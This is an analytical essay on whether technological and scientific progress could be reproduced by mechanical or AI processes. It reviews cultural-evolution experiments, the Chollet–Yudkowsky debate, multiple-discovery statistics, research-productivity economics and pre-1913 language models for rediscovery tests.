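In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a technology can improve while nobody understands it. They asked 140 students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The weights affect the speed in only two ways. The wheel is easier to spin when they are close to the axle, and it starts faster when they are placed off-centre so that its centre of mass is high at release.

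The students worked in chains of five, and each had five tries. Each student after the first saw the last two wheels the previous student had tried, with their speeds. After their tries, the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first.

In 14 of the chains, students passed on only their wheels. The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reaches about 154, so the students closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. The average score on the questions was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

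In the other 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass. Students who inherited a theory about only one of these factors mostly built wheels that fitted it. Compared with students without a theory, they ended up understanding that factor better and the other worse.

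This is some of the best experimental evidence for the mechanism premise, because it shows people getting close to the best design without anyone having to understand the whole. But the students tended to put the centre of mass towards the upper right of the wheel, which was a good idea, so they weren't guessing blindly. Derex and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from an innate sense of physics, everyday experience or school. The track also gave a quick and exact score after each try, and only two factors affected the result, so a theory that was wrong about one factor would do much less harm than if there were fifty.

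### The case for understanding

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that researchers have focused too much on copying and too little on technical reasoning, the ability to work out what physical objects will do. On their view, watching an expert gives people material to reason about, and this reasoning lets them learn the technique and improve it. In 2021 they and their colleagues partly repeated the wheel experiment and found that the students' understanding improved as their wheels got faster. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, a later study of learning from other people's failures, mentions both results and treats the question as open.

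Other work tends to support Osiurak and Reynaud. The brain-imaging study found that areas people use to reason about tools are also active when they watch someone make a tool or teach how to make it, although activity alone doesn't show that the reasoning is necessary. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* had people build and improve baskets, and credits much of their success to reasoning about causes. Teaching helped, but people could manage without it.

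A 2024 critique, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, questions how much students at a screen can tell us about prehistoric toolmakers. All participants in the wheel experiments had learned some physics at school, and they did form ideas about how the wheel worked. A hunter, by contrast, learns to make a bow while also learning to collect the materials, track game and butcher it, among people who depend on the result.

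Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood therefore asked skilled bow makers among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, about the trade-offs in designing a bow, and compared their answers with engineering tests. The bow makers knew a good deal, but they understood only some of the trade-offs. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), the team next planned to study which features of the bows are associated with causal knowledge and which are not. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

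Understanding is most useful when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* illustrates this with Plato's example of a traveller to Larissa, who is better off knowing why a road is the right one as well as which road to take. Similarly, a cook who knows that the manioc recipe removes cyanide can change it safely when she runs out of firewood.

This makes the simplicity premise harder to defend. A very short program could do what people did if they made their tools only by copying and making small random changes. But if they also needed to reason about physical objects, the program would need that ability too, and nobody knows how long a description of it would be. The mechanism premise is unaffected, because reasoning about causes could also follow rules, and neither side in the dispute claims otherwise.

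### Choosing whom to copy

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested whether a difficult method survives when learners can see who is good at it. They recruited 3,450 people online and divided them into 20 populations of 12 generations each. Each person had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. The computer swapped any pair that was in the wrong order, and people scored more for using fewer comparisons.

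Most people who used a recognisable method used selection sort or gnome sort, both already known to computer scientists. In selection sort, a person compares the image in position 1 with each of the other five, then the image in position 2 with each of the later ones, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons and is easy to explain. In gnome sort, a person compares neighbouring images. Whenever a pair swaps, she follows the moved image back towards the start until a comparison produces no swap, then returns to where she left off. This takes 5 comparisons if the images start in the right order and about 11 on average if the order is random, but she has to keep track of her place, and the method is harder to describe.

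In the first generation, everyone worked alone, and only 13% used gnome sort. From the second generation on, people chose among possible teachers, and in ten of the twenty populations they could see the teachers' scores first. Gnome sort came to dominate eight of those ten populations, while selection sort dominated nine of the ten that couldn't see scores. Over the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without, compared with 0.33 for people working alone.

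Gnome sort remained hard to teach. Nearly two-thirds of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers. The method survived because so many people chose to learn from its users that enough of them succeeded, as with the 20-step recipe. A follow-up experiment found that people learned complex methods mainly from demonstrations and less from written descriptions. If this holds generally, software that learns only from text misses some of what skilled people pass on.

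Since 13% of people found gnome sort alone, the experiment shows how a population keeps a rare invention, but not how people build something that no individual could. Learners could also use an exact score to choose whom to learn from, whereas a young scientist has to rely on reputation, which can be wrong for decades. Programs can copy one another's files perfectly, so they don't lose methods in transmission, but they still have to choose which files are worth copying.

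### Group size and the case of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and their set of tools was much simpler than the mainland's. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,500 years ago. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population was too small to keep its harder skills.

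In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then somebody surpasses it. The average skill changes from one generation to the next by

change = −α + β × (ln *N* + 0.577)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. A skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at *N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 times β, this takes about 620 people. If α is 9 times β, it takes about 4,550, slightly more people than Tasmania may have had. So a skill that is a little harder to copy may need several times as many people to maintain it.

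The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depend mainly on their environment and the risk of going hungry, and that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the food they chose to pursue. In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues argued that Henrich's model links population to complexity only under implausible conditions, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record. For example, the model assumes that every learner can find and copy the best person in the whole population, but children in small societies learn many skills from their parents.

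Other evidence supports Henrich. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Boyd compared ten island societies in Oceania and found that the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, though ten is a small sample. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work, reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger groups and in partly connected ones, whose separate parts can preserve different ideas. But the laboratory groups are tiny and play for only about an hour. Group size can probably matter, but this evidence doesn't show whether it explains what happened in Tasmania.

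Running a million copies of a program does not by itself give software the benefit of a large group. In Henrich's formula, β multiplies the effect of *N*. Copies that all make the same guesses have a β near zero, so adding more of them does almost nothing.

### Brains and civilisation

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the software library Keras, argued against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design ever better AIs at increasing speed. He thinks human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, in things like language, books and tools, and that an individual brain is one component. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a few thousand words and nothing to read. Chollet argues that building an AI takes a civilisation, so no person could do it alone, and he expects that no AI could build its successor alone either.

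In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) similarly reject the "myth of the heroic brain", their name for the idea that the raw power of individual brains explains human inventiveness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Chollet passage by passage in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He says several of Chollet's arguments would also prove that people can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees. He argues that chimpanzees are part of a larger system too, yet humans built rockets.

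Chollet cited children who grew up without human company and never acquired ordinary human abilities. Yudkowsky answers that an animal's development can evolve to rely on anything that is always present. For example, the visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, even though much of its structure is inherited. Children have always had other people around them, so their brains may need company to develop even if the information they get from it is neither very large nor hard to replace.

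Chollet had also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a mathematical theorem says no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is orderly, so the average over all possible problems is irrelevant. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails from a coin that may be biased, the rule gives the probability of another head as

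(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of 151/227, or about 67%, that the next flip is heads. It contains no information about any particular coin, yet its estimate approaches the true bias of any coin as the flips accumulate. Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence is a much more general learner of the same sort, and that a machine could be more general still. This is an argument for the simplicity premise, though physics is much harder to learn than the bias of a coin.

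Yudkowsky's main example is Go, which players had studied and written about for centuries. AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. He says human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens", a point Byrnes later developed. He adds that groups of people are a poor guide to what a single system can do, because people share ideas slowly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online.

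The Go example is weaker than it looks, because researchers in very few sciences can evaluate results as quickly and easily as they can score a board game. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by guessing that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but experiments outside their computers did not speed up, AI research might go only 50 times faster.

Chollet's view is easier to reconcile with the argument about progress than his conclusion suggests. If intelligence lies in a civilisation, software could try to reproduce the civilisation, using many programs, a shared archive and instruments for observing the world. That would be expensive, so his argument applies mainly to the premise about cost. A language model trained on human writing has already absorbed much of what Chollet says lies outside the brain. His example of a gifted person living 10,000 years ago is therefore a much stronger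 objection to the claim that software could reproduce progress from scratch than to the claim that it could do so starting from human writing.

### Machine discoveries that people kept

Machines can also add to the knowledge that people hand down. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they made ten moves through a network, winning or losing points on each link. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each, but people usually avoid losses.

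The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines learned by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. In five minutes, the machines practised on 1,000 networks and people practised on six. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine.

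Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and in nine of them it lasted through every later generation. By the end, every player in those 15 populations had learned from a machine directly or through a chain of other people. Between 30% and 50% of each generation could describe the strategy in words. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) had found that algorithms could improve people's performance but that human bias might keep the algorithms' solutions from lasting. The visible scores in the 2025 experiment may have helped people overcome this bias, since machines had no lasting benefit in Brinkmann and colleagues' simulation when learners copied at random.

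The machines made a small discovery without inheriting anything from human text, though the researchers gave them the game, its scoring and the learning algorithm. They had 1,000 practice networks, compared with six for people, and a score after every move, so their advantage was mostly speed. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism premise for problems with a fast evaluator, and shows that people can make a machine's discovery part of their own culture. The machines did not build on what people later did with it.

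### Simulated societies

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) simulates how a society's problems change along with its tools. It uses two strings of 0s and 1s, one representing the society's technology and the other its needs, problems and goals. The model has no individual people or agents and uses no human text.

The technology is effective if the two strings match. Effectiveness, *E*, is 1 minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The society's resources are then

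*R* = (length of the problem string) × *E* − (length of the technology string) × (1 − *E*)

Suppose the technology is 1011 and the problems are 10110. One edit makes them equal, so *E* is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8, and *R* is 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2, or 3.2. Resources determine how many changes the society can try in each generation. Each change removes, flips or adds a random digit in one of the strings. The society accepts some changes at random and accepts the others only if they improve the match.

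Societies began with two-digit strings and a reserve of 100 units of resources. About 98% of the runs ended when the society ran out of resources. When nearly all changes had to improve the match, societies lasted longer but usually stayed small, with strings of about 11 digits, because their tools and problems fitted each other too well for anything to change. Growth without an apparent limit was rare and appeared mostly when selection was fairly strong for both strings but some random changes still got through.

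The 98% figure averages over many settings, including ones with almost no selection, so it isn't an estimate of how often real societies fail. Unlimited growth was also possible partly because Winters and Charbonneau assumed that longer problem strings always offer more resources. And a string of 10,000 digits is not knowledge of anything. The model is still relevant to Deutsch's objection that scientists revise their objectives, since a short program can revise its problems and solutions together. But we can't learn from it whether the new problems are worth solving.

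Agents built on language models start with much more. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares with 20 agents at the start. The agents look for food, send messages to their neighbours, reproduce, and live for at most 100 time steps. They can also leave written notes, which the paper calls artifacts, that others can read, edit or destroy. The agents' language model doesn't change during a run, so what one generation learns can reach later ones only through notes, messages and the short memory each agent keeps for itself.

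The researchers compared eight versions of this world, running each five times. Claude models then read the logs, judged how new each note was and traced which earlier notes it built on. The table gives averages for four versions.

| Version | Time steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
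| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents unable to read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected to eat, and soon died out. The longest chain of notes building on earlier ones averaged 175 in the standard version and 102 when food was plentiful. In some of these chains, greetings and offers of help developed into a detailed plan for sharing energy. Chains were necessarily short when agents couldn't read notes.

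*TerraLingua* takes this as evidence that cumulative culture can arise among artificial agents under the right conditions. The evidence for accumulation is fairly good, but the evidence for improvement is weak. Chains in the standard version had more time to grow because its runs lasted four times as long as those with plentiful food. Per time step, chains were longer where food was plentiful. In the standard version, only about 0.4% of the notes scored above 3 out of 5 for novelty. Cumulative culture has made people better at surviving, but there is no sign that the notes did the same for the agents. Populations that couldn't read notes survived longer than those that could, though with only five runs of each version, that difference could be chance.

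The agents also inherited a great deal from human text. Their notes included a "collaboration wiki", orders from a command hub and manifestos for freedom, but they didn't have to invent shared records or protest against authority, because people had already written about both. The experiment therefore tests the head-start version of the claim, and only on how agents organise themselves. A better test of improvement would put new agents into two copies of the same world, one with old notes from a thousand steps and one without, and see which group found more food.

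## What the historical record of discovery shows

Laboratory groups last about an hour, but the record of science and invention spans centuries and includes names, dates and patents. If knowledge grows through mechanical processes, its pace should depend much more on things people can count, such as how many researchers there are and how much they already know, than on the birth of a particular genius. Sociologists have tested this by collecting cases in which several people independently made the same discovery, and economists by comparing productivity growth with research effort.

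### Several people, one discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such independent discoveries and inventions. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260 cases by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily.

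In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He noted that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple discovery, since historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed this out.

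He had earlier made a bolder claim, quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*. He said that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons, which only one person ever made, are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left much of his work unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries independently, as Georg Ohm did with the law of electrical resistance, decades after Cavendish.

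If Merton is right, progress doesn't depend on irreplaceable minds, which removes one reason to doubt the mechanism premise. But this doesn't show that the discoverers were following rules, since two people who have read the same books and are working on the same problem could also have the same flash of insight.

The lists may also exaggerate how alike the discoveries were. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen men whom historians credit with the conservation of energy, and found that they had not really all said the same thing. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia-style article, reports critics' objections that treating discovery as a product of the scientific community leaves out the education, focus and passion of the people who make it, and can't account for singletons. Merton's reply about singletons is hard to test, because once somebody has published a discovery, other people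 stop looking for it.

### The Poisson model

Suppose 1,000 people could each make a certain discovery, and each has an independent chance of 0.0008 of doing so. On average 0.8 people will make it, but the actual number varies. When many people each have a small chance, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is μ, the probability that exactly *k* people succeed is

μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!

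If, for illustration, an average of 0.8 people make a given discovery, nobody makes it 45% of the time, one person does 36%, two do 14%, and three or more do 5%.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his early papers, Simonton reports that a Poisson distribution can account for almost all the variation in how many people independently made each discovery on Merton's list and on Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded in 1978 that a large proportion of possible discoveries go unmade, and that luck matters so much that the "great genius" theory does no better than the theory that discoveries are inevitable. In 1979 he compared genius, chance and the spirit of the times as explanations, using 579 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person) and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the times.

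However, lists of multiples include only discoveries made by two or more people, so the Poisson distribution is fitted only to the relative numbers of cases with two, three or more discoverers. If the average is 0.8, for example, there should be about 27 cases with three discoverers for every 100 with two. The large number of unmade discoveries is extrapolated from such ratios, and famous cases with many claimants are probably easier to find than obscure ones with two. Simonton himself thought that the lists missed many cases with few discoverers.

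A good fit also doesn't reveal the process behind each event. In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus Bortkiewicz showed that the number of soldiers killed by horse kicks in a Prussian army corps each year follows a Poisson distribution, but this didn't explain why any particular horse kicked. The distribution requires only many small, independent chances, so discoveries could follow it whether they came from rules, insight or lucky accidents in the laboratory.

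### How common multiples are

The economist Matt Clancy points out that lists of examples show only that independent discovery is possible. His *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that measure how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. But only 1.2% said this had happened to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5% over a whole project if people were on average halfway through. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model in one database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. For American patents, a generous count of disputes over who invented something first gives a rate of only 0.02%.

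These rates are far below the ones in the example. If the average number of discoverers were 0.8, about 35% of the discoveries people made would be multiples. For that share to be 3%, the average would have to be about 0.06.

| Number of discoverers | Average of 0.8 | Average of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94% |
| One | 36% | 5.7% |
| Two | 14% | 0.2% |
| Three or more | 5% | less than 0.01% |

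The two columns can both be right about different ideas. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, but not for others. Many people work on a famous problem at once, so the average number of independent discoveries is high, and these cases end up on historians' lists.

Clancy also estimates how long an idea would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54% to 67%. The estimate assumes that the annual chance stays constant as knowledge grows and that all ideas are alike, and he doubts both assumptions.

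Wars are better tests because they separate scientists who would otherwise read one another's work. During the First World War, scientists cited papers from the enemy side 85% less than before. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike every year until the war ended, so the two groups were not simply making the same discoveries separately. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that American mathematicians had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking colleagues about one problem, then learned after the Iron Curtain fell that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

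Merton's claim that all discoveries are multiples in principle therefore looks too strong, at least over a few decades. Mathematics developed in different directions on the two sides of the Iron Curtain. This is fairly encouraging for software. If there are so many useful ideas that researchers seldom find the same ones, additional researchers should mostly find new things, provided they don't all make the same guesses.

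### New ideas from old ones

One explanation of how knowledge builds on itself is that new ideas are combinations of old ones. *Scientific Creativity* (2021), an article by Simonton, cites a study in which Thagard analysed 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions and could break every one down into a combination. This perfect result is a little suspicious, because almost anything is a combination of something, as every sentence is a combination of words. Knowing which combinations people try would be more informative.

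Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into an economic model. He compared research to an agricultural station that develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Suppose there are 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and 1% of pairs give a useful new idea. After trying all the pairs, researchers have about 150 ideas. These make 6,225 untried pairs, and 1% of those give another 62 ideas. The number of untried pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas, so eventually researchers have far more pairs than they can test. The main theme of *Recombinant Growth* is that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. For AI, this would make testing the bottleneck, and a program that only generated more candidates would do little to relieve it.

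In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) lets people combine any number of ingredients, so *K* ingredients give 2^*K* possible recipes. If the quality of each recipe is random and very good recipes are exponentially rare, the best of *N* recipes has an average quality of about ln *N* + 0.577, the same expression as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. The best recipe scores about 70 with 100 ingredients and about 139 with 200. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best recipe's quality, so if the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, so does quality.

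This explains how a rapidly growing number of possible recipes can produce only steady growth. But 100 ingredients give about 10^30 recipes, too many to test one by one. The model assumes that researchers find the best recipe, and the mechanism and cost premises concern how they do so.

In introducing the problem, Jones also warns against inferring causes from totals. In a Pareto distribution, a few items are very large and most are small, as with the sizes of cities. The economist Samuel Kortum showed that steady exponential growth can result if the quality of ideas has a Pareto distribution. Another economist, Xavier Gabaix, showed that exponential growth can produce Pareto distributions. So an economist who finds both patterns in the record can't tell from them alone which one produced the other.

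### Researchers, existing knowledge and growth

Economists usually describe the growth of ideas with an equation that leaves out where ideas come from. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, write it as

new ideas per year = *A*^φ × *Z*

where *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *Z* is the amount of research, counting an able researcher for more than a less able one. The exponent φ measures the effect of existing knowledge on new research. If φ is above 0, each discovery makes the next one easier. If it is below 0, researchers are using up a limited supply, like people fishing in a pond.

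The economist Michael Kremer tested a version of this in 1993, using estimates of the world's population over the last million years. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, that φ is 1, and that better technology lets more people survive. Under these assumptions, a larger population should also grow faster in percentage terms. In his figures, the world had roughly 170 million people around the year 1. By 1900, the population was about ten times as large and growing about ten times as fast. The pattern held until the 1960s, when birth rates fell in richer countries.

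Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same as their order by size. This agrees with the laboratory studies of group size, but four regions make a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides population. Most estimates of ancient populations are little better than informed guesses. A large population was also not enough for rapid progress, since the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when China had many times as many people.

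Kremer's value of φ, which is 1, doesn't fit recent decades because it implies that the percentage growth of ideas rises in proportion to the amount of research. Ekerdt and Wu cite Bloom and colleagues' 2020 finding that American spending on research and other intellectual property has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, after adjusting for the wages of educated workers to approximate the number of researchers. Yet productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen, so each unit of research now yields at most a twenty-third as much percentage growth as it did in the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues also found that keeping up the pace of chip improvement has required a rising number of researchers.

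Part of this fall depends on how progress is measured. Bloom and colleagues measure growth in percentages, and a 2% gain is a larger absolute improvement in a productive economy than in a poor one. In 2022 the economist Thomas Philippon argued that productivity tends to grow by roughly constant amounts, in which case constant research effort would produce constant absolute gains. But research effort has risen greatly, so even on his measure the gain per researcher has fallen.

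If φ is below 1, long-run growth depends on how fast research grows. The percentage growth of ideas is *Z* divided by *A*^(1 − φ), so it stays constant only if *Z* and *A*^(1 − φ) grow equally fast. This gives

long-run growth of ideas = growth of research / (1 − φ)

The share of people who do research can't keep rising forever, so in the long run the number of researchers grows only as fast as the population. If the population stops growing, the percentage growth of ideas falls towards zero.

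### Who becomes a researcher

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that part of the fall in research productivity is temporary. The share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s, mostly because far more people go to college. If the most able people were already doing research, the newcomers would lower researchers' average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu compared people who moved into or out of research with people who stayed in their jobs. Workers who left research had earned less than the researchers who stayed, and workers who entered research had earned more than the colleagues they left behind. If earnings reflect ability, people on the borderline between research and other work were less able than the typical researcher. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

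The fall in average researcher ability has a large effect on the estimate of φ. A fall of 49% over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3% a year and productivity by a steady 1%. If all researchers are equally able, 1 − φ must be 3. If average ability falls by 1.2% a year, effective research grows by only 1.8%, so 1 − φ is 1.8. The same future population growth then produces about 1.7 times as much long-run growth. Ekerdt and Wu's own estimate is 1.85 times.

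Earnings are an imperfect measure of research ability, since firms also pay for other skills. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence from patents. They looked at inventors' first ten years of patenting and found that those who started in the 2010s received roughly 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year and field of the patent. They acknowledge that the later inventors may be just as able but have more to learn before reaching the edge of their field, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge.

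Noah Smith, the economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argues that AI removes both problems. A capable artificial researcher can be copied without lowering the average, and it can learn a whole literature far faster than a student can. That seems right if such a researcher exists. It would not remove the decline that comes from φ, because software would be searching the same pool of ideas. Whether AI research could speed itself up enough to make up for this is a separate question.

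### What the totals leave out

The equation has no term for instruments, though they can suddenly change how hard a discovery is. Dutch spectacle makers were selling telescopes by 1608, and within about three years Thomas Harriot, Johannes Fabricius, Christoph Scheiner and Galileo Galilei had all observed sunspots through telescopes. The average number of discoverers for a detailed study of sunspots must have been close to zero before the telescope and was well above one soon afterwards. People also have to trust a new instrument. *Studying Early Stage Science*, an essay on the beginnings of scientific fields, describes how Galileo struggled in 1610 to convince scholars in Bologna that the telescope was reliable.

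Knowledge can also go unused. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same pattern. In the equation, Mendel's paper would have counted toward the stock of ideas for 34 years before it affected much research.

The effect of institutions is harder to measure. Simonton's early studies linked the development of eminent European thinkers to political fragmentation and to the presence of role models in the previous generation. Across seven countries, he found that war seemed to encourage science in the next generation in England and Russia and discourage it in Spain, with no significant relationship in Germany or Italy. He had at most 16 periods of 25 years for each country, so some of these differences could be chance. The essay on early science adds that the course of research is hard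 to predict. It cites the dispute between Luigi Galvani and Alessandro Volta over twitching frogs' legs, which led to the first battery.

Long periods with little growth are a more serious difficulty. Early humans made stone handaxes to much the same design for over a million years. Kremer attributes this to a very small population, Deutsch blames cultures that suppressed new ideas, and a third possible explanation is that the earliest toolmakers had smaller brains than ours. The slow growth fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show which conditions software would have to reproduce.

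The same limit applies to the process inside a single discovery. If every researcher followed a fixed procedure that succeeded once in a thousand attempts, there would be the same number of multiples, the same growth and the same falling returns as if researchers had a flash of insight once in a thousand attempts that no procedure could produce. The historical record is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism premise. It is more informative about the cost premise, because software would have to match or reduce the amount of research behind each gain, whatever the process is.

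The historical record of discovery provides almost no evidence about the simplicity premise, although the equations that describe the record are short. The pressure of a gas in a bottle also follows a short equation, based on the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. That equation is nearly the same for hydrogen and carbon dioxide, so a pressure gauge can't distinguish between them.

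## Tests of whether AI can rediscover later science

In a rediscovery test, researchers give a program what people knew before a discovery, withhold the discovery itself, and see whether the program makes it. Historians can't rerun the original discovery to see what process produced it, but every step the program takes follows a rule. A success would therefore be direct evidence for the mechanism premise, at least for that one discovery.

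### Hassabis's question and the Einstein Test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this kind for AGI. Developers would train a model only on text from 1911 or earlier, then see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The cutoff year for a model's training data strongly affects what the test measures. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small enough region. He soon published the idea and returned to it in a 1911 paper. A model trained on all the physics published by 1911 would therefore start with the idea and only have to find the equations. To test whether a model can come up with the idea itself, developers would need a cutoff before 1907.

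In May 2026 five researchers published a fuller protocol, which they called the Einstein Test.

1. Developers hand over their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and collects what people knew before it. The system trains on that material and nothing else.
3. The testers describe the puzzle that scientists of the time faced, such as the strange behaviour of light before special relativity.
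4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The fourth step makes the test fairer than one that relies on reading alone, but the third is difficult to do fairly. Because the testers know the answer, they also know which few of the thousands of facts available to scientists at the time matter. If they tell the system to think about why all bodies fall at the same rate, they have done part of Einstein's work, and the system no longer has to choose the problem itself. The five researchers recognise the danger of a "guiding hand", but they leave others to settle the details, including time limits and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

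### Models that have read only old books

Several developers have begun with the most basic requirement, a capable model trained on no modern text. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's size in parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then on old physics writing. After that, he used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain certain experiments. One is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if the light's frequency is high enough, however bright it is. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on his physics test and mentions a later version that did better.

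There are several reasons not to read much into that score. It is the highest the model reached during training. The experiments are ones that physicists now know overthrew the old theories, and the training rewards the model for concluding that those theories fail, so it learns to look for faults in them. Version 6 also seems to have started from Hla's standard 22-billion-token model, which had seen some post-1900 data, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his notes on another version. He has since built a second series from a cleaner base.

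Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* describes how Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They say models like theirs might answer Hassabis's question, but Talkie can't, because its training text extends fifteen years past general relativity. They have begun testing whether models trained on pre-1931 text can learn from a few examples to write programs in Python, which dates from 1991.

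*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. The text predates Einstein's final equations, but it is all in English. Einstein wrote his papers in German, and the account of curved-space mathematics that Grossmann found for him was in French. TypewriterLM would therefore have to reproduce Einstein's work without much of the material he used.

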